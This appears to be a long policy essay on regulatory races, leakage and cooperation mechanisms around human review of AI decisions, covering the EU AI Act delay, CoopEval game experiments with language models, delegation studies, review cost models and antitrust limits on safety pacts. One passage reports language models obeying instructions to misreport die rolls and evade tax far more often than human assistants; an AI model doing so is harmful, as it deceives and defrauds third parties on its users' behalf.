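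A human-review mandate could push work abroad faster than carbon rules do, because an insurer can send its files to another country overnight, while a steelmaker needs years to build a plant there. But a health insurer needs a local licence and contracts with local hospitals, so it can't move the whole business as easily as its software.

The harm also differs, because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the climate equally wherever a company emits it, while an unreviewed refusal harms a particular patient. If an insurer moves its decisions about domestic patients abroad, those patients are no better off than before the law. But if it loses foreign customers to a careless foreign competitor, the harm falls on people the law was never meant to protect. AI research is more like carbon, since a disaster at a foreign laboratory could harm people in other countries.

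Officials can estimate a factory's emissions from the fuel it buys, but they can't detect a skipped review from purchase records. For these reasons, the 27% average is not a forecast for human review.

### When governments compete

Governments may loosen their rules to attract business or to keep the business they have. Suppose two countries both require review. If only one drops the requirement, it attracts business worth 3 from the other, but unreviewed decisions harm its own residents by 2. If both drop it, no business moves and residents of both countries suffer the harm.

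| | Country B keeps its rule | Country B drops its rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A keeps its rule** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets −3, B gets 1 |
| **Country A drops its rule** | A gets 1, B gets −3 | A gets −2, B gets −2 |

Each country gains 1 by dropping the rule, whatever the other does, so both drop it and each ends up with −2. The governments face the same prisoner's dilemma as the insurers.

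In this model, a country drops its rule if the business at stake is worth more than the harm to its own residents. If the harm were 4, both countries would keep their rules. But if half of that harm fell on people in the other country, each government would count only the 2 that fell on its own residents and would drop its rule. Each country would then end up with −4. Governments are therefore most likely to race when their companies' mistakes harm foreigners.

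A country can compete for business by enforcing its law weakly, without changing the law itself. Other governments can respond quickly to a new law because it is public, but weak enforcement is harder to see. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model regulation as a series of moves in which a government sets a rule, companies comply with it or evade it, and the government then steps up enforcement or tolerates the evasion. They argue that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator and so prevented it from enforcing the GDPR.

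*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a widespread belief that countries must give up safety rules to win the AI race. In 2025, for example, the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and supporters warned that the country would lose to China without it. The ban did not become law.

Abiri thinks governments overestimate what they would gain, because a lead in AI doesn't last. The performance gap between American and Chinese models had recently shrunk from 9% to 2% in 13 months. In the countries' game, a lead that disappears within months may be worth less than the harm of 2, in which case keeping the rule is better. But governments may still race if they believe the lead is worth more than it is.

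### Why Europe postponed its rules

The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, including the human oversight required by Article 14, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, came into force less than a week before that date. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys.

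Competition with other countries was clearly one reason for the Omnibus. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) places it within an agenda "to boost Europe's competitiveness". The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Council, Parliament agree to water down AI Act* reports that the wider effort to simplify digital rules followed complaints from businesses that the rules made it harder to compete with American and Asian rivals. *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027* (Mukherjee and Meijer, 2025) also mentions a wish to head off criticism from large technology companies.

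The official explanation in the regulation is more practical. The technical standards that would tell developers how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise those developers. This is a serious reason, because companies would have had to follow rules whose details nobody had settled, sometimes under an authority that did not yet exist. It would apply even if no other country were developing AI.

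The details of the postponement support both explanations. The Commission first proposed that the duties begin 6 or 12 months after it confirmed that standards or other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates (Niestadt 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). That design fits the explanation that standards were missing. The final law instead fixed those latest dates, as the technology lobby group CCIA Europe had requested. This gave companies certainty, but the duties now cannot begin earlier even if the standards are ready.

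Missing standards also don't explain some of the other changes. The Commission expected its proposal to save businesses up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half of that would come from relaxing the duty to ensure that staff understand AI, while the postponement would account for €68 million to €204 million. The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical. In Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025), Peter Norwood of the campaign group Finance Watch called the plan a strategy to "deregulate to accelerate" and warned that biased AI could deny people loans without their knowledge.

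Lawmakers loosened some rules, but they kept a simplified version of the registration requirement that the Commission had wanted to remove and added a ban on apps that create fake nude images of real people.

Missing standards probably explain why the EU needed a delay, while concern about competitiveness helps explain the fixed dates and the other cuts. The end of 2027 will be a better test, because if the standards are ready by then and the EU postpones the duties again, competition with other countries will be the more likely reason.

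The new dates also create a loophole. A developer that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. A company could therefore rush out a system in November 2027 and then avoid improving it.

### Remedies for leakage

| Remedy | What it prevents | Main weakness |
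|---|---|---|
| Rules tied to where the affected person lives | Escaping the law by moving offices | Regulators may struggle to punish companies abroad |
| Conditions for access to the market | Foreign companies selling without review | Companies may leave a small market |
| Border adjustments | Foreign suppliers undercutting careful ones | Officials must know whether anyone reviewed the decisions |
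| Mutual recognition | Duplicate audits in each country | Companies may choose the weakest regulator |
| Minimum standards among a club of states | Members undercutting one another | Business can still move to outsiders |

For health insurance, the most natural remedy is to apply the law to every refusal that affects a resident, so that an insurer cannot avoid it by moving its claims department. This also removes most of the competitive disadvantage, because every insurer that serves the same patients must follow the same rule. The GDPR already applies to some companies outside the EU. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, distinguishes this kind of legal reach from cases where foreign companies follow European rules for other reasons.

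A regulator may struggle to inspect a foreign company's office or collect a fine, but it can threaten to exclude the company from the market. The AI Act covers companies anywhere in the world that put AI on the EU market, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* notes. Suppose a foreign insurer earns 3 a year in a country before paying for review, and review there costs 1. The insurer does better to comply and keep 2 than to leave, but if it earned only 0.8, it would leave. A regulator can therefore demand more of foreign companies when its market is large.

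Border adjustments deal with services that companies buy from abroad. If a foreign contractor assesses insurance requests without review and charges $25 less for each, a $25 border charge removes its price advantage. In the climate models that Chen and colleagues reviewed, border charges lowered leakage by about 8 percentage points but did not eliminate it. They would be harder to apply to human review, because the contractor could falsely claim that a doctor had checked each request.

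Under mutual recognition, countries accept one another's certificates, so a company needs one audit instead of ten. This makes careful review cheaper, but it also lets companies choose the most lenient certifier. If nine countries require reviewers to catch 60% of planted errors and the tenth requires only 10%, a company can get certified in the tenth and sell in all ten. The countries need to agree on a minimum standard before they recognize one another's certificates.

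Minimum standards work better when they cover more of the places where business could go. In the climate models, leakage fell by almost 5 percentage points for every additional 10% of world emissions covered. Who joins also matters, and Chen and colleagues cite a study predicting that leakage through lost competitiveness would fall from 28% to 3% if China joined the EU's efforts.

A club can also restrict trade with outsiders, as the Montreal Protocol did. Suppose this halves the business that a country attracts by dropping its rule, from 3 to 1.5. That is less than the harm of 2 to its own residents, so the country does better by keeping the rule, whatever other countries do. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects countries with similar interests to try to form clubs, but thinks that the high stakes and differing interests will push countries towards isolation.

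### When large markets export their rules

A large market's rules can sometimes spread without a treaty. When the EU required USB-C charging ports, Apple adopted them worldwide instead of making two kinds of phone. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. *Reconceptualizing the Brussels Effect amidst the looming tech oligarchy*, published by Ideas on Europe, lists her five conditions for it: a large market, a capable regulator, strict standards, inelastic targets and indivisible standards. According to the Network Law Review, the last two mean that regulation must not greatly change demand for the product, and that companies must have some reason not to make separate versions for the EU and elsewhere.

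Human review often fails the last condition. Suppose a company's AI makes 1 million decisions a year in the EU and 4 million elsewhere, and European law requires a control that lets people override the AI. Once the company has built the control, including it in every version costs almost nothing, while maintaining a second version without it might cost $500,000 a year. The company will probably include it everywhere.

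Now suppose the law also requires a person to review each decision, at $25 per decision. Extending this review to the rest of the world would cost $100 million a year, and the company can avoid that by changing a setting. So it will split its service and review only the European decisions. If it earns less than $25 million a year in Europe before paying for review, it will do better to leave the European market. The Brussels effect may therefore spread software that people can oversee, but not the practice of overseeing it.

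Predictions about the spread of the AI Act as a whole vary. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, expected parts of it to spread. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they expected this to happen especially through large American technology companies with high-risk systems. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* predicts a more limited effect. Lancieri and colleagues now think a general Brussels effect is unlikely in the short to medium term, because AI regulation is too closely tied to rivalry between states. They point out that Meta and Apple have held back some of their newest AI from Europe, citing legal uncertainty. Such decisions can pressure a government to loosen its rules, since voters notice a missing product more easily than a harm they have avoided.

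Other governments may also copy the rules, sometimes because companies that already comply want their competitors to face the same costs. But Ideas on Europe describes companies that lobby for European-looking rules while trying to weaken their content. A weakened rule on human review, for example, might require only a doctor's signature.

Spreading a rule to other countries can also do harm. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) calls the export of EU digital rules "regulatory imperialism" because it raises costs for poorer countries and makes it harder for their companies to compete with Western ones. A country with very few doctors might reasonably prefer a quick answer from AI to a reviewed answer that takes months.

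### Acting before rivals do

If countries cannot reach an international agreement, one can still act alone. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argued that the United States should be willing to slow its own AI developers even if China does not do the same. Most of its proposals concern AI development, but one also limits delegation. This proposal, like Amodei's later plan, would make companies wait before using a new model for AI research, but its wait would be perhaps nine months.

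The usual objection to slowing American AI developers is that China would overtake the United States. The AI Futures Project replies that this would also slow Chinese developers, because they train their models on the outputs of American models, use algorithms discovered in the United States, and would have less advanced technology to steal. In climate policy terms, this is negative leakage, because restraint at home reduces the activity abroad.

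The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by roughly four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped completely. That means Chinese developers would advance at only a third to two-thirds of the pace American developers kept before stopping. The estimate depends on how much Chinese developers rely on copying American work. If they could match the earlier American pace on their own, they would catch up in only four to eight months.

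Even if the estimate is right, China eventually catches up. The AI Futures Project accepts that the United States could gain at most about a year by acting alone, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades. It argues that a year is still valuable if developers use it to make AI safer and protect their models from theft. China might follow the American example, and if it was about to take the lead, the United States could speed up again. Speeding up again might be difficult, because the government would have to notice the danger in time and restart work it had spent months restricting.

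If a lead disappears within months, as Abiri suggests, it is a poor reason to give up safety rules. But a country that pauses will also lose its lead within months, and with it the time it hoped to gain.

The case for acting alone is different for ordinary delegation. American restraint would not slow a foreign insurer, which can drop human review without copying anything from American insurers. But a country risks less by acting first, because it can require human review from every insurer that serves its residents. A government has no such power over an enemy's weapons, and slowing its own military's use of AI will not necessarily slow the enemy's.

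A country that regulates first can also keep the option of loosening its rules later. The AI Futures Project suggests that the United States could match any similar rules China introduces, and relax its own limit on risk if China speeds up. This resembles tit-for-tat between governments, and it is likewise vulnerable to misreading the other side. If American officials mistook ordinary Chinese progress for an acceleration, they would relax their own limit, and China would then have a real reason to speed up.

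## Experiments that compare the mechanisms

Most experiments on cooperation test one mechanism at a time, so they do not show whether rivals would do better with a contract, a long relationship or a public record of behaviour. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of mechanism, using AI models as the players.

The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasoned before it answered. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and left the names of the games out of the instructions so that it could not recall a textbook answer. Every combination of models played three times. Each model made 8,586 decisions, for a total of more than 50,000.

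They played four games in which everyone gains if all cooperate but self-interest points the other way:

- a prisoner's dilemma like the insurers', with payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0 in place of 4, 2, 5 and 0;
- a trust game, where one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who multiplies it and decides whether to share;
- a traveller's dilemma, where two sellers name a price from $2 to $5 and the cheaper one takes business from the other;
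- a public goods game, where three players decide whether to pay into a pot that grows by half and is then split equally.

### How each mechanism worked

Under repetition, a model played with the same partners each round and received the history of the last three rounds. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another. Under reputation, the model played with new partners each round and received their recent records. A more detailed version of the reputation mechanism also showed how those partners' earlier partners had behaved.

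A mediator is a third party that chooses for any player who hands over its decision, following a rule that everyone knows. For the insurers, the rule might be to keep review at both companies if both hand over the decision. If only one does, the mediator would drop review at that company. This protects an insurer in the same way a conditional commitment does.

A contract sets payments between the players that depend on what they do. Suppose an insurer that drops review must pay 2.5 to one that keeps it. If only one insurer drops review, it then gets 2.5 instead of 5, and the other gets 2.5 instead of 0. Keeping review becomes the dominant strategy, and if both keep it, no money changes hands.

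The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each model proposed one, all of them voted, and the game used the winning proposal. A model could still refuse to accept the contract or to let the mediator choose for it.

The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is the payoff if all players defect and 1 is the payoff if all cooperate.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust | Traveller's dilemma | Public goods | All four games |
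|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, more detail | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

### Why equal mechanisms gave unequal results

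Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of these mechanisms has an equilibrium where everyone cooperates, provided that repeated games are likely enough to continue. Each still has an equilibrium where everyone defects, so the differences in the table come from how well the models found and played the cooperative one.

Repetition shows this most clearly. The threat of permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation at a discount factor of 1/2 in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, and at 1/4 in the traveller's dilemma. The experiment used a higher discount factor, 0.8, yet repetition achieved 0.77 of the possible gain in the prisoner's dilemma and only about a third in the other two games. In those two games, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the opening round, when there was no earlier defection to retaliate against.

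Reputation failed, and unexpectedly, the models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. Extra detail made the results worse. People may handle reputation better, since an earlier experiment suggests that they give more under reputation than when they deal repeatedly with the same partner. The low scores are therefore weak evidence against publishing insurers' review records.

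Contracts worked better than mediators mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen did not reliably delegate their choices to a mediator. A good contract made cooperating clearly the best move, but a model offered a mediator still had to work out that delegating would benefit it. Only one player needed to design a good contract, because the others usually voted for it and accepted it. An industry might likewise need only one well-drafted agreement.

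But contracts can also redistribute the gains. In the public goods game, the average player earned 1.44 points under contracts, close to the maximum of 1.5 from full cooperation. Claude averaged only 0.85, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, though its results varied widely between runs.

The ranking also changed in a stag hunt, which the researchers ran as a separate check. Out of a possible 5 points, players averaged 3.67 with no mechanism, 4.33 with contracts, 4.71 with mediators, 4.79 with repetition and at least 4.89 with either form of reputation. Contracts seem to have confused the weaker models in a game where the main obstacle to cooperation is uncertainty about what the other players will do. The insurers face a stag hunt when the delegation charge is between 1 and 2, so an elaborate contract may be the wrong mechanism for them in that range.

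### What selection for high payoffs did

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which users switch to whichever models earn the most. All six models began with equal shares of the population. Over 1,000 steps, a model's share grew if it earned more than the others and shrank if it earned less.

Without a mechanism, selection removed the most cooperative model, GPT-4o. It cooperated about half the time in most of the games, the other models exploited it, and the average payoff fell from 0.07 to 0.02. Selection instead raised the average payoff to 0.99 under repetition, and to 1.00 under mediators and under contracts. The researchers could not run this test for reputation.

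With mediators, Claude and the two Gemini models each earned about 0.86 on average, while GPT-4o earned 0.24, because a model that does not delegate its choice to the mediator misses the gains from joint cooperation. GPT-4o's share therefore shrank, so the remaining models met reliable partners more often and cooperation yielded even higher payoffs.

Cooperation rose in this simulation because the models that were bad at it disappeared, not because any model learned. That process would take much longer among insurers and could not happen among states. The population also began with several models that would cooperate, unlike an industry where everyone has already dropped review.

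### When people hand their choices to an agent

Other experiments test what happens when people let software play for them. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) studied 246 people, mostly students. Groups of six had ten rounds to contribute a total of 120 units from their own money. If a group fell short, everyone in it had a 90% chance of losing whatever they had kept.

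| Who made the contributions | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| Six people | 8 of 12 |
| Six agents that people chose from a list | 13 of 15 |
| Six agents that people programmed | 7 of 8 |
| Three people and three agents | 11 of 16 |

The researchers suggest that delegation acted as a commitment, because people had to choose a strategy before the game and could not abandon it later out of temptation or anger at someone who contributed less. But the samples are small, partly because the pandemic cut the experiment short, and the difference between 8 of 12 groups and 20 of 23 could easily be due to chance. Delegation also made payoffs more unequal, and most participants said they would rather play for themselves next time.

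A larger follow-up, *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), reports less favourable results. In it, 460 people played in groups of four, with a 50% risk of loss. In the first game, 42 of the 71 groups that used agents reached the target, compared with 37 of the 44 groups that played for themselves. When players could choose among five contribution levels instead of three, about 50% of the groups that used agents succeeded, compared with about 91% of the groups that played for themselves.

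People who programmed agents contributed something in more rounds, and those whose group had failed increased their contributions in a second game, so they were not more selfish. Their groups missed the target because a commitment that prevents people from cheating also prevents them from correcting mistakes. Nobody could adjust an agent partway through, so some groups contributed far too much and others fell slightly short.

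Delegation can also make people less honest. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran 13 experiments. In one, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls and earned more for reporting higher numbers, so they could profit by lying. Honesty depended on how they gave their instructions:

| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
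|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote exact rules for a machine | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train a machine | About 50% |
| Set a machine's goal between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave almost the same results. When people gave written instructions to cheat fully, language models obeyed about 95% of the time in the die-roll task and 60% in a tax-evasion task. Human assistants obeyed only about 25% to 40% of the time, even though they lost money by refusing. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions. The study tested older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may obey less often.

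The results for goals are the most worrying for human review. A manager who would never order staff to refuse valid claims might tell an AI to minimise the cost of claims and let it work out how.

Rivals may not be able to tell from the results whether someone has delegated. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants who could secretly let a language model decide for them did so about 41% of the time. Payoffs were almost the same as when everyone knew they were dealing with a person.

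### When human control lowers the payoff

The experiment closest to human review is *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), in which 243 people bargained over coloured chips in groups of three. Each group played three games with the same AI model in different roles. An advisor suggested moves that the player could change, a coach commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate acted without asking for approval. Players could ignore the AI on any turn.

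Earlier groups without AI had achieved 54% of the largest possible gain from trade. Access to the delegate raised this by 8.4 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for the advisor and 2.6 for the coach. The delegate's effect was no longer statistically significant after correcting for tests of all three roles (p = 0.10). Despite the delegate's larger estimated effect, more participants preferred the advisor (44%) than the delegate (19%).

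Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter". Players changed 29% of the advisor's proposed trades, more often shrinking than enlarging them, and after hearing from the coach, they kept their own decision to accept or reject an offer 96% of the time. However, AI-assisted trades were about as common and nearly as valuable with the advisor as with the delegate. Most of the difference came from trades that people proposed without help, which were better in the delegate games for unclear reasons. Players also had only 60 seconds to propose a trade, and waiting for the AI took about ten of those.

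Even if the effect is real, it does not show that insurers should drop review, because the AI traded better than people did and a bad trade harmed nobody outside the game. The researchers suggest letting the AI act unless a person vetoes its decision within a set period. For medical refusals, that could easily become another way to approve every decision without reading it.

### What carries over to firms

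CoopEval's contracts worked under ideal conditions. The models were given the payoffs, the system recorded every move, and payments followed automatically. But if an insurer's rival discovers only 30% of breaches, a payment of 2.5 has an expected cost of 0.75, less than the 1 the insurer gains by cheating. The score of 0.80 is therefore weak evidence about contracts that nobody can check.

These experiments also differ from a delegation race because they test whether players cooperate through AI agents, not whether firms restrain their use of AI. Cooperation through agents can even conflict with restraint. In the collective-risk games, delegation worked as a commitment because nobody could step in once play had begun, whereas human review is meant to let people step in.

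Firms could still commit early to reviewing an AI's decisions without binding themselves to follow them. For example, an insurer could lock its review step into its software for a year, so that managers could not switch it off after a bad quarter, while its doctors could still overturn any refusal.

### An experiment on review itself

In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) list as an open question whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative and honest. They suggest experiments in which people and AI agents interact repeatedly. To study the delegation race, the players' choice in such an experiment would have to be about human review.

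Participants could run competing insurers, each with a manager and a reviewer. Each round, an AI would recommend refusals, some of them wrong, and the manager would decide how many the reviewer checked and for how long. Review would cost money, and cheaper insurers would win customers. Each wrongful refusal that got through would reduce a real donation to a patients' charity. The payoffs would average 4, 2, 5 and 0, but managers would have to learn them from experience. Customers would come and go at random, so managers could not be sure from a bad round that a rival had cheated.

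The experiment would need five treatments. One would have no mechanism. Two would use repetition, with the same rival each round and an 80% chance of another round. Two would use a contract that makes players pay 2.5 for dropping review, with a new rival each round so that nobody could retaliate. For each mechanism, breaches would always be detected in one treatment and 30% of the time in the other.

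In theory, repetition would outperform contracts when breaches are hard to see, reversing CoopEval's ranking. With a 30% chance of discovery, the contract should fail because the expected penalty is smaller than the gain from cheating. Repetition should still sustain cooperation, because at a discount factor of 0.8 the threat of permanent retaliation deters cheating with only a 12.5% chance of discovery. But players may retaliate too little, or mistake a run of bad luck for cheating and punish honest rivals.

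The main measure should be the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. The researchers should also record harm to patients and what insurers earn after paying for the mechanism.

Suppose a mechanism raised the share of groups that keep effective review from 30% to 60%. An experiment would need about 42 independent groups per treatment to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. With four insurers in each group, the whole experiment would need nearly 1,700 people, about seven times as many as the bargaining study.

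## What restraint costs

Joint restraint is worth 2 a year more to each insurer than the race, but insurers have to pay reviewers, and patients have to wait for them. Reviewers sometimes overrule an AI that was right. In the earlier example with three-year breakdowns, mistaken punishments took 0.22 a year from each honest insurer. The remaining gain of about 1.8 has to cover inspections, disputes and any secrets that inspectors expose. Rules may also hold back better technology or forbid risks worth taking.

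### When review is worth paying for

In this invented example, an insurer's AI decides a million requests a year and gets 5% of them wrong. Each review costs $25 for a doctor's time and $5 for the delay to the patient. Reviewers catch 60% of the AI's errors, but they also turn 0.5% of its correct decisions into wrong ones. Every wrong decision does $1,000 of harm. The insurer can review every request, none of them, or a fifth chosen by a filter. That fifth contains four-fifths of the errors.

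| Policy | Cost of reviews and delay | Wrong decisions | Total cost, including harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | $0 | 50,000 | $50 million |
| Review the selected fifth | $6 million | 26,800 | $32.8 million |
| Review everything | $30 million | 24,750 | $54.8 million |

Reviewing every request costs more overall than reviewing none, because the 800,000 requests outside the selected fifth contain few errors. Checking those requests costs $24 million and prevents only about 2,050 wrong decisions, after accounting for the reviewers' own mistakes.

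In general, if q is the AI's error rate in a group of requests and H is the harm per error, reviewing that group is worthwhile when

[0.6q − 0.005(1 − q)] × H > $30.

The next table shows the harm per error at which each policy is cheapest.

| AI's error rate | Review nothing | Review the selected fifth | Review everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Below $127 | $127 to $2,960 | Above $2,960 |
| 5% | Below $259 | $259 to $11,700 | Above $11,700 |
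| 1% | Below $1,560 | Above $1,560 | Never |
| 0.1% | Always | Never | Never |

In the last row, the AI alone makes 1,000 errors a year. Reviewers who checked everything would correct 600 of them and introduce about 5,000 new ones. A law that permanently required full review could therefore become harmful as AI improved. The table's figures apply only if reviewers stay attentive, which becomes harder as errors become rarer.

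These are the total costs across all parties, and the insurer may bear only some of them. If it pays for 20% of the harm, a $1,000 error costs it $200. At an error rate of 5%, it would review nothing, even though reviewing the selected fifth would save $17 million overall. A mechanism that made it review the selected fifth would be valuable, but one that made it review everything would cost $22 million a year more than reviewing only that fifth.

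### Whether people improve AI decisions

Experiments provide some evidence on how often reviewers help. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. According to the summary in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 when the AI was better.

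Generative AI has not changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Results varied widely, and combinations tended to do better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. AI agents found and read the papers with only limited human checking, so some of the data may be wrong.

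Many of these experiments gave people an AI assistant instead of asking them to check an AI's decisions. They also compare the person and AI working together against whichever does better alone, while an insurer that drops human review is left with the AI even if the person would do better. The averages therefore do not show that review usually makes decisions worse, but they are a good reason to test review before requiring it.

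Studies in medicine and law disagree on whether AI makes more accurate decisions than people. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) found that replacing a Wisconsin judge with a risk score or a language model would have made bail decisions less accurate, and that giving the judge the score's recommendations did not improve accuracy.

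Human review is most likely to improve accuracy when the reviewer knows something the AI does not. For example, a doctor who phones the patient's hospital may learn why an unusual treatment is necessary. If the doctor only reads the same file as a more accurate AI, they have less to add, and they may pay less attention because the AI is good. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2022 experiment in which recruiters given a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than those given a deliberately flawed one.

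Where the AI is more accurate, the case for human review has to rest on other benefits. One is accountability, since a patient may want somebody who can hear an objection and answer for the decision. Another is maintaining doctors' skills. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths that can become cancer. In colonoscopies without AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients beforehand and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall.

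A third benefit is keeping control if the AI fails. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a faulty update makes the insurer's AI wrong in 20% of cases. If the insurer learns of the fault only after six months of complaints, it will have made about 100,000 wrong decisions, which cost $100 million at $1,000 each. Checking a random 1% of decisions costs $300,000 a year and should reveal the fault within days, saving almost $1 million a year on average. These checks are worthwhile even if the AI normally errs only 0.1% of the time. Keeping control may therefore require far fewer reviews than correcting individual decisions. Doctors could maintain their skills by deciding some cases without AI.

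### When a safety pact resembles a cartel

The insurers could face the same payoffs if they were choosing premiums instead of review, so the threat of retaliation that sustains joint review could also sustain high premiums. A review pact at least gives customers fewer wrongful refusals for the extra cost, while price-fixing gives them nothing. But rivals that meet to compare staffing and costs for a review pact will also find it easier to fix prices.

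Section 1 of America's Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing and limits on output, as illegal whatever the justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a pause agreement between AI laboratories might be one of these, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

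A pact to keep human review is probably easier to defend, since it governs how insurers make decisions rather than how much insurance they sell, but it could still fail under the rule of reason. In 1978 an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the Sherman Act itself. Insurers who said competition forced them to cut review would be making much the same argument. They also cannot rely on the industry's old antitrust exemption, most of which Congress removed for health insurance in 2021.

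The features that make a pact effective also create legal risk. Felstead points out that commitments, notifications, verification and penalties all help prove that an agreement exists. A contract that makes each insurer forfeit a deposit of 2.5 for dropping review would be unusually clear evidence. Separate contracts with a common auditor would be safer. A law that required restraint would remove most of the risk, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

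On 18 September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over what they had said about slowing down, alleging an illegal agreement. The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, so even asking for permission can add to a company's legal risk.

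That risk may also deter more modest cooperation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) gives joint safety testing and information sharing as examples. Just Security reports that employees of leading laboratories often cite their own lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central reason for not cooperating more.

### Exemptions and the objection to them

American companies currently have little official guidance on collaborating with competitors. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines in December 2024 and asked for public comments on possible replacements in February 2026, as *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance* describes. The agencies were still working on an update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

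AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both an exemption and new regulations. He thinks such regulations would protect established companies from new competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse".

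Narrower exemptions are possible. An article in Lawfare suggests copying the existing exemption that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. An amendment proposed in June in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would require a company to prove it had acted in good faith and only for a permitted purpose, and would not permit price-fixing or dividing up a market. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a July bill, also contains an exemption, but its definitions concern theft, copying and sabotage of AI models, so it would probably not protect a pact to keep human review.

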